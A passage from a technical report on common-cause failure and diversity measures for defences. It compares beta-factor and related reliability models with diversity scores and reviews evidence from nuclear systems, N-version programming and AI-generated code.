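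Their extra questions also show that "diversity" on a checklist is narrower than disparity in a diversity score. Questions about independent manufacturers, supplies and maintenance come under separation, while the diversity heading mainly covers different technologies, separately developed software and different test methods. A planner who calculates d from shared dependencies therefore measures parts of both headings.

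To avoid having to invent points for the new questions, Govardhan Rao and colleagues made nearly all of them worth one point each. A heading provides high support if it gets full marks, medium support if it gets at least half, and low support otherwise. They then calculate

β = CCS/T × MCCV.

CCS is the common cause susceptibility score. Each heading adds 10 points for low support, 5 for medium and 1 for high. T is the highest possible total, which is 100 for ten headings. MCCV is the highest β the assessor considers possible in the industry. It is 10% if the industry's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. In a worked example with two headings rated low, seven medium and one high, CCS is 20 + 35 + 1 = 56 and β is 56/100 × 10% = 5.6%.

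A high CCS therefore means weak protection and a high β, whereas a high total in the standard's checklist means strong protection and a low β. The same paper reverses the weights, with 1 for low support and 10 for high, when it describes the earlier method for space launch vehicles that inspired the formula. With those weights, a system rated high under every heading would get the highest possible β. They make sense only if "low" and "high" describe the system's susceptibility rather than its protection. Anyone who uses the formula should check that improving a protective measure lowers β.

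The formula is easy to extend but rather crude. One "no" among the 15 questions on separation moves that heading from high to medium, and six more make no further difference. The judgement about safety culture affects the result more than any single heading does. If the assessor in the worked example had rated the culture poor, the same answers would have given 16.8%.

Govardhan Rao's 2026 thesis also compares the standard with failures at Alstom, the railway company where she worked during the research. She found 30 common-cause events in the company's reports from 2020 to 2024.

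| Type of cause | Events at Alstom | Weight of the matching measures in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | 19 | 20% |
| Design | 10 | 52% |
| Environmental | 1 | 28% |

Documentation that wasn't detailed enough was the most common single cause, with five events. Yet a system with none of the operational protections can get a β of 1% for logic and 2% for sensors and final elements, the second-best band in the standard.

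Those two values come from the checklist, because the sample of 30 events leaves out failures that affected only one component and so can't provide a β. The sample also doesn't prove that the standard's weights are wrong, since a company that tests its equipment thoroughly against heat and vibration should expect few environmental failures. Alstom originally complained that the standard's β values were too high and forced it to add expensive safety features. But if the checklist neglects operational causes, its values could be too low. Counts of single failures would help determine whether the values are too high or too low.

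Even so, the sample is a useful warning to a planner who concentrates on buying from different suppliers. Products from different suppliers can still fail together if the same team installs them all from the same inadequate instructions.

### When one β is not enough

In Fleming's model, either a single component fails alone or the whole group fails. Like most models of its kind, it also treats the components as interchangeable, with the same failure rate. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that it works well for two components but underestimates the reliability of larger groups.

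The alpha-factor model deals with partial failures by recording how many components each event disables. For a group of m components, αₖ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly k of them. Suppose three similar detectors have had 100 failure events, of which 90 disabled one detector, 8 disabled two and 2 disabled all three. Then α₁ is 0.90, α₂ is 0.08 and α₃ is 0.02.

These events contain 90 + 16 + 6 = 112 detector failures. In 22 of them, at least one other detector failed too, so β is 22/112 = 0.196. If each detector is down 10% of the time, Fleming's model puts the share of time with all three down at 2.0%, because it treats every shared failure as a failure of all three. If we keep the pairs separate, the figure is the sum of three parts:

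- One event disables all three detectors: 0.0054.
- One event disables a pair while the third detector is down for its own reasons: 0.0017.
- Three separate failures, or two different pair failures, coincide: 0.0007.

The total is 0.0078, or about 0.8%, so the single β overstates joint failure by a factor of more than two.

The multiple Greek letter model contains the same information in another form. It keeps β and adds γ, the fraction of shared failures that involve at least three components, which is 6/22 = 0.27 here. A group of four components needs a third parameter, δ. Both models require more data than Fleming's. In this example, the estimate for triple failures uses just two events.

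Neither model takes account of why the components failed. O'Connor and Mosleh extended the alpha-factor model to do so, and illustrated it with invented figures for a cooling system with three pumps. Pumps 1 and 2 have the same maintenance team and stand in the same room, while pumps 1 and 3 have only an installation procedure in common. For each cause, an analyst multiplies the fraction of pump failures that it accounts for by the chance that such a failure spreads to another exposed pump:

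| Cause | Fraction of failures | Chance of spreading | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 50% | 5.69% | 2.8% |
| Maintenance | 35% | 3% | 1.1% |
| Installation | 15% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The first two rows apply to pumps 1 and 2, which gives 3.9%. Only the last row applies to pumps 1 and 3. On these figures, pumps 1 and 2 are 37 times as likely to share a failure as pumps 1 and 3, though a planner who counted shared dependencies would find only twice as many.

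### Components that belong to several groups

Shorthill and colleagues wanted a method that needs less data but still allows for different coupling factors. They adopted a modified beta-factor model, which Kančev and Čepin had proposed in 2012. A component can belong to several common-cause groups, each with its own β. The component's β values add up to the fraction of its failures that are shared, and its other failures are independent.

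Suppose that three detectors, each down 10% of the time, follow the same procedures, which gives them a group β of 0.05. The first two are also in the same building, which adds a second group with a β of 0.05. All three detectors are down in

0.005 + (0.005 × 0.095) + (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.095) = 0.0062, or 0.62% of the time.

The first term represents a failure of procedures. The second represents a problem in the building while the third detector is down for an unrelated reason, and the last represents three independent failures. A single group with a β of 0.1 would have given 1.07%.

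In the reactor example, all eight processors run the same software, and the group β for all eight is 0.429. The processors also work in four pairs, each with its own sensors, and both processors in a pair can fail together when their shared readings trigger a bug. The group β for each pair is 0.568. The two values add up to 0.997, which leaves only 0.3% of software failures independent. Shorthill and colleagues note that this agrees with their assumptions about identical software, but they had adjusted the scoring table with those assumptions in mind, so the agreement doesn't test the method. The β values can add up to more than 1, in which case an analyst has to scale them down.

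The beta factor is hard to apply to a portfolio of cyber, biosecurity and information defences, mainly because it requires the components to be alike. Suppose that an intrusion detector is down 10% of the time and a wastewater surveillance programme 2% of the time, and that both use one cloud provider. A β of 0.1 implies that the provider is down 1% of the time if calculated from the detector's figures, but 0.2% if calculated from the programme's. O'Connor and Mosleh's method has a similar restriction. In their cooling system, two generators share a room and a maintenance team with pumps 1 and 2. A flood in that room could stop all four, but the method's rules don't allow a group that contains both pumps and generators.

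One way round this, described by Rausand, is to include a known shared cause in the model as an event with its own probability. If the cloud provider is down 1% of the time, the detector and the surveillance programme both stop for that 1%. The outages make up a tenth of the detector's downtime and half of the programme's, so no single β could describe both. Engineers then use a beta factor, or a related method, only for the shared causes that are too numerous to list. A planner who already has a table of dependencies can do the same by entering each provider's outages separately and using β for whatever the table leaves out, such as an undiscovered flaw in products from different suppliers.

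## Diversity scores and beta factors on the same defences

Portfolios X and Y have the same diversity score, D = 4/15. In X all three defences use cloud provider 1, while in Y each pair of defences shares a different dependency. If we assign each dependency a probability of failure, we can calculate how often the defences would fail together and check which measures come close to that result.

### How often all three defences fail

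If each dependency has an illustrative 2% chance of failing in any year, independently of the others, then all five of a defence's dependencies survive the year with a probability of 0.98⁵ = 0.904. If losing any one of them makes the defence fail, each defence fails in 9.6% of years.

Any two defences share one dependency, and each has four that the other doesn't use. Both fail if the shared dependency fails. Otherwise, both fail only if each loses at least one of its other four, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴ = 0.0776 for each defence. The chance that both fail is therefore

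0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0776² = 0.0259, or 2.6%.

This is true of every pair in both portfolios. In X, the same reasoning works for all three defences, with a cube in place of the square:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0776³ = 0.0205, or 2.05%.

Y takes longer, because it has three shared dependencies. Each defence uses two of them and has three dependencies of its own, and it loses at least one of those three with a probability of 1 − 0.98³ = 0.0588. All three defences can fail in the following ways:

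- All the shared dependencies survive, but each defence loses at least one of its own: 0.98³ × 0.0588³ = 0.0002.
- One shared dependency fails and stops two defences, and the third defence loses at least one of its own: 3 × 0.02 × 0.98² × 0.0588 = 0.0034.
- Two or three shared dependencies fail, which stops everything: 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012.

The total is 0.0048, or 0.48%. Three defences that shared nothing would all fail in 0.0961³ = 0.09% of years. Joint failure is therefore about 23 times as likely in X as it would be without sharing, and about five times as likely in Y. Over 1,000 years, the averages are:

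| Years in which | Portfolio X | Portfolio Y | No shared dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| no defence fails | 769.0 | 784.7 | 738.6 |
| exactly one fails | 194.2 | 147.1 | 235.5 |
| exactly two fail | 16.3 | 63.4 | 25.0 |
| all three fail | 20.5 | 4.8 | 0.9 |

X is the riskier portfolio if the planner most fears losing every defence at once. But at least two defences fail in 68 years out of 1,000 in Y, compared with 37 in X. These defences do different jobs, so two failures may be more than the response teams can handle. If the teams can contain one failure a year, 73 failures go uncontained in Y and 57 in X. Nuclear engineers also have to decide how many failures a plant can tolerate before they can compare designs. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992), partial failures usually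 add little to the risk of core damage, but their importance depends on how many components the plant needs.

The comparison also depends on the length of the period, because unrelated failures are more likely to coincide within a year than within a month. Counting by year therefore makes X look better relative to Y. If we count by month and keep the yearly chance of losing each dependency at 2%, all three defences fail in 0.17% of months in X and 0.0034% in Y, so X is about 50 times worse rather than four times. The gap widens because losing one dependency stops all three defences in X, while Y has to lose at least two in the same month.

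### Why pairwise figures can't separate X from Y

Portfolios X and Y match on every pairwise measure. In both, each pair of defences has a d of 0.8, fails together in 2.6% of years, and has a failure correlation of 0.19. A planner with perfect records of every pair, but no record of all three defences together, could not tell X from Y.

Those records would allow a rate of joint failure for all three defences anywhere from zero to 2.6%. The three can't all fail together more often than any two of them do, so the rate is at most 2.6%. It could be zero because the three pairs might always fail in different years. X is near the top of that range and Y is near the bottom.

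The range gets wider in larger systems. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, define a "pairwise beta factor" as the fraction of a component's failure rate that comes from events which also disable one particular other component. In X and Y it is 1/5, since one of each defence's five dependencies also stops any given partner. Lagos and Ávila set six models of simultaneous failure to the same pairwise beta factor. At 20%, in a system of 30 components, the average number that fail in the first event ranges from 1.24 to 6.0 across the models.

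The model with the lower average is more alarming because about one event in 121 disables all 30 components, although components mostly fail one at a time. In the model with an average of 6.0, each event gives every component a 20% chance of failing, so about six usually fail together and all 30 almost never do. Both models give the same figures for every pair of components.

This need not conflict with an older finding cited in the IAEA's guidance. In European and Scandinavian exercises, the choice of common-cause model hardly mattered, provided analysts used a consistent set of data. Unlike pairwise data, such a set can include how often three or four components failed together, and a model with enough parameters can reproduce those counts.

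Looking at the whole portfolio doesn't automatically solve the problem. X has 13 different dependencies and Y has 12, so a simple count ranks X as more diverse. Van Dam's measure also ranks X higher, at 2.41 to Y's 2.27, as it did with his words that all share one letter. Ecologists have indices for comparing several sites at once. *Individual-based multiple-unit dissimilarity* describes one that adds up the number of species each pair of sites shares, then subtracts the number all three share. Applied to dependencies, it gives an overlap of 3 − 1 = 2 for X and 3 − 0 = 3 for Y. This overlap equals the 15 entries in each portfolio's table minus the number of different dependencies, so it gives the same ranking as a simple count.

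The count tells us something about how often failures occur, but nothing about how many defences fail at once. X has 13 things that can go wrong instead of 12, so it has slightly more years in which something fails.

Zeta diversity, another measure from ecology, works better. Deane, Hui and McGeoch (2023), in *Two dominant forms of multisite similarity decline*, use it to measure the average number of species shared by two sites, then by three, and so on. Applied to the dependencies shared by one, two and three defences, it gives 5, 1 and 1 in X, and 5, 1 and 0 in Y. The third figure is higher in X because all three of its defences share a cloud provider.

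But in a long list of defences, an average can hide the same weakness. If three defences out of ten share a provider and nothing else overlaps, only one of the 120 possible trios has a dependency shared by all three members, and the average is 0.008. Adding up each column of the dependency table is easier. The largest total is the most defences that a single loss would stop, which is three in X and two in Y.

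### One portfolio, several values of β

The three-channel formula from reliability engineering can reproduce both results if we choose β to fit. With each defence failing in 9.61% of years, the chance that all three fail is

β × 0.0961 + ((1 − β) × 0.0961)³.

A β of 0.208 gives 2.05%, the figure for X, and a β of 0.0415 gives 0.48%, the figure for Y. So β separates the portfolios where D does not, but only because we already knew the answers. An analyst who started from the causes of failure would get different values depending on what counted as shared:

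| What β measures | Portfolio X | Portfolio Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of a defence's causes of failure that also stop one particular partner | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Fraction that also stop at least one partner | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Fraction that also stop both partners | 0.20 | 0 |
| Value that reproduces the yearly chance of joint failure | 0.21 | 0.04 |

In X the definitions agree, because the one shared cause stops everything, as in Fleming's model. In Y they give values from 0 to 0.40. An analyst who counted every shared failure would put 0.40 into the formula and predict joint failure in 3.9% of years, eight times the actual rate. Using figures for pairs would give about 2%, four times the actual rate.

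Even the fitted β of 0.04 for Y depends on the length of the counting period. No single cause in Y stops all three defences, so β reflects coincidences between separate causes, which are rarer in shorter periods. With monthly counts, the fitted β falls to 0.004 for Y but stays at 0.20 for X.

One more number, γ from the multiple Greek letter model, would distinguish the portfolios. It is the fraction of shared failures that involve at least three components, and it is 1 for X and 0 for Y. Estimating γ requires records of triple failures, but data on events that disable more than two components are usually sparse, according to *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013). If cloud provider 1 fails in 2% of years, a decade of records from X has an 82% chance of containing no such outage.

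Engineers collecting real data have also had trouble deciding which failures count as shared. *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems*, by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF, describes a review of about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. Of 279 dangerous hidden failures in shutdown valves, 68 (24%) belonged to common-cause events, but SINTEF suggested a β of 12%. The fraction for a whole population can be well above the β for a pair, because a cause that disables a few valves out of a thousand needn't affect a failed valve's partner. The suggested β values for all seven types of equipment were between 11% and 20%, compared with 5% to 7% in the handbook engineers had been using.

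SINTEF defines β for a redundant pair and applies correction factors when there are more than two components. But the researchers also counted simultaneous failures of valves in different parts of a plant that were not backups for one another. They did this because a gas leak might require several of those valves to work. A planner could likewise count simultaneous failures of an intrusion detector and a wastewater programme. The result would describe the chance of losing both during one emergency, but not whether one can replace the other.

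### Changes that affect only one measure

Suppose that cloud provider 1 is much more reliable than the other dependencies and fails in only 0.1% of years. Joint failure in X drops to

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0776³ = 0.0015, or 0.15%,

but D stays at 4/15. Y also uses this provider, for two of its defences, and its joint failure drops to 0.30%. X is now the safer portfolio, even by the standard that made it look worse before. The ranking changes when the provider fails in about 0.27% of years.

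An assessor could weight each dependency by its chance of failing. The d between any two defences in X would then rise to 0.988, and D would rise to 0.329. This would separate X from Y, but they would tie again if every dependency were equally likely to fail, because the weights would be equal.

D can also change while the rate of joint failure stays the same. Giving the intrusion detector in X 80% of the budget lowered D to 0.136, but the defences would still fail together in 2.05% of years because their dependencies are unchanged. The lower score correctly reflects more concentrated spending, not a higher risk of outages.

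The difference affects what a planner buys. There are two obvious ways to fix X:

| Change to portfolio X | D | Years in which all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 2.05% |
| Move the fake-account detector to a second cloud provider, which also fails in 2% of years | 0.311 | 0.25% |
| Keep one provider for all three, but choose one that fails in 0.1% of years | 0.267 | 0.15% |

Both changes help a great deal, but D shows no benefit from the better one. That ranking depends on the 0.1% figure being accurate. If the provider's true figure is 0.3%, joint failure is 0.35% and the second provider was the better choice.

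A single β would reflect both improvements, but a reader couldn't identify either of them from β alone. A β of 0.21 for X is equally consistent with a shared cloud, a shared team of analysts or a shared budget, and each needs a different remedy.

Standard practice with β would probably also exclude these three defences from the analysis because they are too unlike one another. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) confirms this restriction for the usual models. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally groups only redundant components of one system. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* gives two reasons: the failure data come in that form, and groups spanning several systems would be too large for the models. It calls the omission "nonconservative", meaning it tends to understate the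 risk.

The same guidance gives an example of what such grouping can miss. Some reactors use both electric motors and steam turbines to drive their feedwater pumps, so that a power failure can't stop all the pumps. At one plant in 1998, the packing that seals the pumps failed in both kinds. A table of dependencies with a column for the packing would have shown that both kinds of pump relied on it.

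### What each measure needs

| Measure | What it needs | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, with d from shared dependencies | A dependency table and each defence's share | Overlap between pairs, and concentration of money | Causes shared by three or more defences; how often anything fails |
| Number of different dependencies | A dependency table | How many things can go wrong | How many defences each loss stops |
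| Largest column total | A dependency table | The most defences that one loss can stop | How likely that loss is; combinations of losses |
| A single β | Failure records or a checklist | How often shared causes affect similar components, including causes nobody has listed | Which cause is responsible; partial failures; differences between components |
| Explicit failure model | A dependency table and the odds of each loss | The chance of every combination of failures | Causes missing from the table |

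In Govardhan Rao's terms, the calculation for X and Y was an explicit model because it represented each shared cause separately, whereas the beta-factor model is implicit.

### Using the measures together

D is easy enough to calculate for every portfolio under consideration, and from several points of view. A low D is a reason to investigate a portfolio, but a high D doesn't rule out problems, because X scores as high as Y.

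A common-cause group is a set of defences that one cause can stop. Each column of the dependency table with two or more entries lists one group, so X has one group of three and Y has three groups of two. Shorthill and colleagues' version of the beta-factor model can use these groups directly. With a β of 0.2 for each group, it gives joint failure in 1.97% of years for X and 0.46% for Y, both close to the exact figures.

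The columns also need checking against one another. Suppose that in Y, AI model B runs on cloud provider 1. The fake-account detector has a contract with cloud provider 2, but it depends on model B, so an outage at provider 1 now stops all three defences. Joint failure rises from 0.48% to 2.28% of years, which is worse than X. Neither D nor the column totals will change until someone adds provider 1 to the fake-account detector's row.

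A large organisation will have too many groups to study closely. The IAEA's guidance suggests first giving every group a β of 0.1, which is meant to be pessimistic, and then examining only the groups that contribute most to the total risk. For defences that share a cloud or an AI model, 0.1 may be too low, since SINTEF's field values and the figure for X are all higher.

For the groups that remain, the planner can build an explicit model wherever there is some basis for the odds, such as a provider's outage history. Three defences are easy to work out by hand, but with thirty it is simpler to have a computer simulate random failures over 100,000 years and count the years in which everything stops. This would give roughly 2,050 such years for X and 480 for Y. If nobody knows a provider's odds, the planner can still calculate the value at which the decision changes, like the 0.27% above, and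 judge whether the true figure is likely to be higher or lower.

The same model is useful during an incident. If one defence in either portfolio has failed for an unknown reason, the chance that a given one of the others has failed too is 27%. Once two have failed, the chance that the third has also failed is 79% in X and 18% in Y. Bäckström and colleagues describe three ways to update a reactor's risk after a component fails: treat the failure as isolated, assume that it has affected every related component, or calculate the odds given what has happened. The planner can use the dependency table to help choose between these methods. If the intrusion detector in X stopped because of its own threat feed, the other defences are no more likely to be down than before, but if cloud provider 1 is the cause, they are certainly down.

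The planner adds a β last, to cover only the causes that the table leaves out. If the planner takes β from records that already include cloud outages and then adds the cloud provider separately, the model counts those outages twice.

This remainder can easily dominate the result. Suppose an unlisted cause stops all three defences in 0.5% of years, which corresponds to a β of about 0.05. Joint failure rises from 2.05% to 2.5% in X, and from 0.48% to 0.97% in Y. Removing every listed overlap from Y would lower its joint failure only to 0.59%. Y's planner would therefore have as much reason to look for hidden weaknesses as to change suppliers.

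## Whether measured diversity predicts fewer joint failures

The calculations for portfolios X and Y assumed that the planner knew nearly everything that could go wrong. Real defences also fail together when two separate designs contain the same mistake. An assessor can only guess how likely that is from how different the designs look, and researchers in several fields have tested such guesses. Nobody appears to have compared D itself with a record of joint failures, so the evidence comes from similar scores and from experiments on software and AI models.

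### Energy supplies that are diverse but not secure

Energy analysts often treat diversity as a stand-in for security of supply. *Energy security and the diversity of energy flows in an energy system* (Hughes and Ranjan, 2014) compared the Shannon index with a set of energy security indicators and concluded that a diverse energy flow need not be secure and a secure one need not be diverse. A related thesis, *A Novel and Generic Method for Examining the Relationship Between Energy Security*, derives the same conclusion from the equations for the two indices. This proves that diversity and security can diverge, but does not show how often they do.

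A country that buys a quarter of its gas from each of four unreliable exporters has a Shannon index of 1.39, while one that gets all its gas from a dependable domestic field has an index of 0. Hughes and Ranjan also count affordability as part of security, so a diverse supply can be insecure simply because it is expensive. Their result is therefore only loosely related to joint failure. But D, like the Shannon index, ignores reliability and would rank the two countries in the same order.

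### A points score for nuclear control systems

Nuclear engineers have a much more detailed score for a reactor's protection system, where one software bug can make all the redundant channels fail. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NUREG/CR-7007, 2010) set out to establish how much diversity is enough to prevent this. Its worksheet has seven attributes with three or four criteria each, and each criterion is a way two systems can differ.

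The weights for the criteria come from 1994 guidance that ranked the criteria by how effective experts thought they were. In an attribute with three criteria, the weights are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and in one with four they are 4/10, 3/10, 2/10 and 1/10. The weights for the attributes depend on how often 15 existing strategies used each attribute's criteria. For instance, a design can meet all four criteria for equipment manufacturers at once, so the 15 strategies could have used them up to 60 times. They used them 15 times, which gives a weight of 15/60 = 0.25.

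| Attribute | Weight | Highest-ranked criterion | Points for meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1.000 | Different technologies, such as analogue and digital | 50 |
| Signal | 0.867 | Different quantities, sensed through different physical effects | 43 |
| Logic | 0.733 | Different algorithms and program structure | 29 |
| Life cycle | 0.683 | Different design companies | 27 |
| Logic processing equipment | 0.644 | Different processing architectures | 26 |
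| Function | 0.600 | Different mechanisms for making the reactor safe | 30 |
| Equipment manufacturer | 0.250 | Different manufacturers of fundamentally different equipment | 10 |

To score a design, an engineer adds up the weights of the criteria it meets under each attribute, multiplies each sum by the attribute's weight, and multiplies the total by 100. The worksheet's sample design meets criteria under four attributes:

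(0.600 × 0.333) + (0.683 × 0.7) + (0.867 × 0.167) + (0.733 × 0.6) = 1.26, or 126 points.

The 15 strategies had a mean score of 271 ± 64. The researchers used that mean as the threshold for an acceptable design, and the sample design scored only 46% of it. A design that met every compatible criterion would score about 425.

These weights are based on what engineers chose, not on evidence of what prevented failures. The researchers assumed that frequent use reflects effectiveness, because engineers learn from experience. That is plausible, but engineers also choose what is cheap, familiar or easy to get approved. Sensing different physical quantities earns four times as many points as buying from different manufacturers, but neither score is based on counts of common-cause failures. The worksheet's points, like those in the IEC checklist for the beta factor, are based on judgements about protection.

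The researchers left NASA and aviation systems out of the weights, partly because their builders relied on very mature development processes instead of diversity. That makes sense in a guide to using diversity, but comparing the failure records of those systems with those of diverse systems could have helped to show whether diversity works better than careful development.

To support the threshold, the researchers cite a typical backup shutdown system, which scored 291, and a proposed one, which scored 336. Regulators had already judged both kinds of system sufficiently diverse, so the scores agree with earlier judgements, but this doesn't show that either system fails less often. The typical system may not be an independent check, because three criteria have 16 recorded uses among 15 strategies, which suggests that this system was accidentally included in the data used to set the weights.

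The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff who review digital control systems, cautions that the scoring method "has not been benchmarked" and should not be the sole basis for accepting a design. It also warns that redundant systems may fail together because of unidentified dependencies or interactions, and the worksheet has no criterion that covers these.

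The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, goes further in *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), arguing that diverse control systems deal with some common causes but not others, add complexity and cost, and divert resources from work that matters more for safety. It wants engineers to identify the credible causes first, then show that they have prevented or limited each one. The institute's members pay for these systems, so it has an interest in needing fewer of them. But it is right that diversity misses some causes, since a backup built to the same mistaken requirement will make the same mistake. In 2023 the commission broadly accepted a staff proposal to allow risk-based arguments, which could include arguments for doing without a diverse automatic backup.

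### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers have tested diversity more directly. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most of them give. The method works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested whether they do by having 27 students at two universities write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random cases. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that the results ruled out independence with high confidence, because different programmers had made similar mistakes.

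Critics doubted that students could stand in for professional developers. But Eckhardt and Lee had already published a model in which separately written programs fail together even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are simply harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a given input. Two programs both fail on that input with probability θ², so over all inputs

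chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is above zero unless every input is equally hard. Suppose one input in ten is hard, each program has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and the other inputs never cause a failure. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.01%. In fact, both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, ten times as often.

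Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that work in different ways and may therefore find different inputs hard. With θ₁ for one way of working and θ₂ for the other,

chance that both fail = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both approaches, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If half of each approach's hard inputs are also hard for the other, both programs in the example fail on 0.05% of inputs, five times the rate expected if they failed independently. If no inputs are hard for both, the programs never fail together. A diversity score can therefore track joint failure only if the differences it measures also change which inputs are hard.

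In the experiments that Bishop reviews, the choice of programming language seemed to have little effect on how many faults the programs shared. Many of the shared faults came from the specification that all the teams used. In one German experiment, specification faults were 12 of the 104 initial faults but 10 of the 18 that survived acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the faults made by individual teams but few of those that came from the specification.

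Voting still helped, but how much varied widely between experiments. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, groups of three failed about a quarter as often as single programs. In a later experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, groups of three were about 13 times as reliable as single ones. Bishop attributes the larger gain largely to better programs with fewer shared faults, after the organisers had tightened the handling of specification problems and tested far more thoroughly.

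Knight and Leveson's task may also exaggerate the problem. It combines many conditions with "or", so an error in one condition doesn't change the output when another condition is true. Suppose two programs have unrelated internal errors with probabilities a and b, and these errors affect the output only when all the other conditions are false, which has probability P. The programs then fail with probabilities aP and bP, and both fail with probability abP. Independence would predict aP × bP, so they fail together 1/P times as often as predicted, or 100 times as often if P is 1%. Many detectors raise an alarm when any one of several rules matches, and their failures could coincide for the same reason.

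### Programs written by AI

AI has made these experiments much cheaper to run. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests and were then run on the million cases. At least two programs failed on 429 of those cases, compared with the 115 expected if programs failed independently.

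Different agent or language labels made only a modest difference. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed on exactly the same cases in 65% of pairs from the same agent, 55% of pairs from different agents, and 55% of pairs in different languages. Two of the conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them.

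Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, which Ron and colleagues consider strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of that gain comes from outvoting a single program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been 173. The accepted programs from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, had no failures, so a buyer who had picked Codex would have done better without a vote, though nobody could have known that before running the tests.

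In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared design differences with failures on a larger set of tasks. They gave 224 programming problems to 12 models, in five languages and with three styles of prompt, then measured how similar the programs' code was and how often the programs failed the same tests.

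In C++, the average similarity was 0.76 between programs from the same model and 0.55 between programs from different models, where 1 means identical code. Using different models changed the failures much less than the code. Across all pairs, shared failures were about two standard deviations above what independence predicts, and using different models lowered this by only 0.36 standard deviations. Changing the prompt had almost no effect on either the code or the failures. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, shared failures rose to 3.39 standard deviations above what independence predicts.

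Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting in groups of five programs from different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Yet the single-model groups were more reliable overall, completely solving 94% of problems, compared with 91% for the mixed groups. This is probably because stronger models produced more programs that passed the initial screening, so they supplied more of the single-model groups. This is another case in which a group of better defences was more reliable than a more diverse group.

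### Shared flaws and the easiest path

Programs that run correctly can still share security flaws. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance: Myth or Reality?* (2011), Garcia and colleagues studied whether existing operating systems differ enough for a group of servers to survive an attack on one of them. Zhang and colleagues cite it as showing that using different operating systems this way is feasible. The best evidence for such a study is the number of flaws that two operating systems share, which is a much closer measure of joint failure than a comparison of their designs.

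Zhang and colleagues compared the designs themselves, using source code from the Chrome browser. Versions 41 and 42 had about 94% of their lines in common, so a network that runs four copies drawn from these two versions has an effective number of 1.05 programs. But the fraction of shared lines is only a guess at the fraction of shared flaws. All four copies are vulnerable if an attacker finds a flaw in the unchanged 94%, whereas a difference of a few lines could prevent a breach if Chrome's developers have just fixed the only known flaw.

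The first of the paper's three metrics, the effective number, describes the whole network, but an attacker who wants one particular database needs only a single route to it. The second metric therefore takes account of where the programs differ, by measuring the least effort an attacker needs. It divides the smallest number of different programs on any route to the target by the smallest number of steps on any route. In the paper's example, the shortest of the six routes take three steps, and one of these needs only two different exploits because the attacker can reuse the first one at the end. The network therefore scores 2/3.

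A network can do well on the first metric and badly on the second. Suppose 20 office machines each run a different program, and the only route to the database passes through three machines that run the same web server. The effective number is 19.9 for 23 installed copies, so the first metric is 0.87. The second is 1/3, because the same exploit works on all three web servers. Adding more kinds of program in the office would raise the first metric without making the database safer.

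The third metric measures average effort as an attacker's chance of success over all routes. In the paper's examples, the attacker has an 8% chance of being able to exploit any given program, and an attacker who can exploit it succeeds against each copy 90% of the time. The table shows the attacker's chance of success against two machines.

| What the attacker has to do | Both machines run the same program | The machines run different programs |
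|---|---|---|
| Breach both machines | 6.5% | 0.6% |
| Breach either machine | 7.9% | 15.4% |

Running different programs makes the attack ten times harder in the first row and almost twice as easy in the second. Both networks have the same programs in the same shares, so they have the same D. A planner therefore needs to know whether the defences stand one behind another or side by side to judge whether a higher D is an improvement.

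Zhang and colleagues then simulated worms and targeted attacks, running each case 500 times. More diversity protected more machines, especially when only 10% of the possible exploits were open to an outsider at the start. In those networks, the share of machines that escaped infection followed the least-effort metric more closely than it followed the other two metrics. Diversity helped less against targeted attackers than against worms, which could exploit only one to three kinds of program. These results support measuring diversity along the attacker's route, but they come from a simulation that assumed a different program needs a different exploit. The experiments on separately written programs suggest that this assumption is often too optimistic.

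### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

If many defensive products rely on the same few AI models, buyers can diversify by choosing some that run on another developer's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are. It compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

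Kim and colleagues also estimated how much this agreement depends on what two models have in common:

| Feature of the pair | Change in agreement, Hugging Face | Change in agreement, Helm |
|---|---|---|
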